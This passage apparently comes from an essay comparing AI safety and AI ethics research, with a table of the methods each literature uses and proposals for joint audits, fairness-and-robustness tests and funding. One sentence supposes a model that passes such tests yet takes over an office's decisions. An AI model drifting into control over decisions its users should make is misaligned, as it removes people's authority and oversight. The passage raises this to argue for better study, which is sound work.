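The two literatures use such different methods that each could fill gaps in the other. The table shows how many papers used each kind of method or evidence, counting only those that Silva and Oduro confirmed.

| Method or evidence | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Analysis of a model's internals | 37.6% | 2.2% |
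| Attacks on a model | 21.4% | 3.5% |
| Studies of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Systems in actual use | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |

Alignment researchers know how to find out what a model is doing and how it fails under difficult conditions. Ethics researchers more often study the people AI systems affect. For example, several ethics papers found that filters meant to remove toxic language from AI systems worked badly for speakers of African American English. A safety team that checked only its benchmark scores could have missed this problem.

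Roytburg and Miller suggest using alignment researchers' tools to audit systems in use, and ethics researchers' methods of public participation to decide which values a model should follow. They also propose tests that a model passes only if it both resists attacks and treats groups fairly. Such a test would be useful, but a model could pass it and still take over an office's decisions. To detect this, alignment researchers would have to study how the office uses the model, and ethics researchers have more experience with that kind of study.

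Ethics groups also have more relevant political experience. They have fought school boards over cameras and worked with unions and claimants, while safety researchers have mostly advised national governments and companies. Both sides have rich funders, but those funders support few of the same grantees. A joint study of a welfare office might therefore need two grants, one from a funder that wants the study to identify a mechanism for future catastrophe and one from a funder that wants claimants to set the study's goals.
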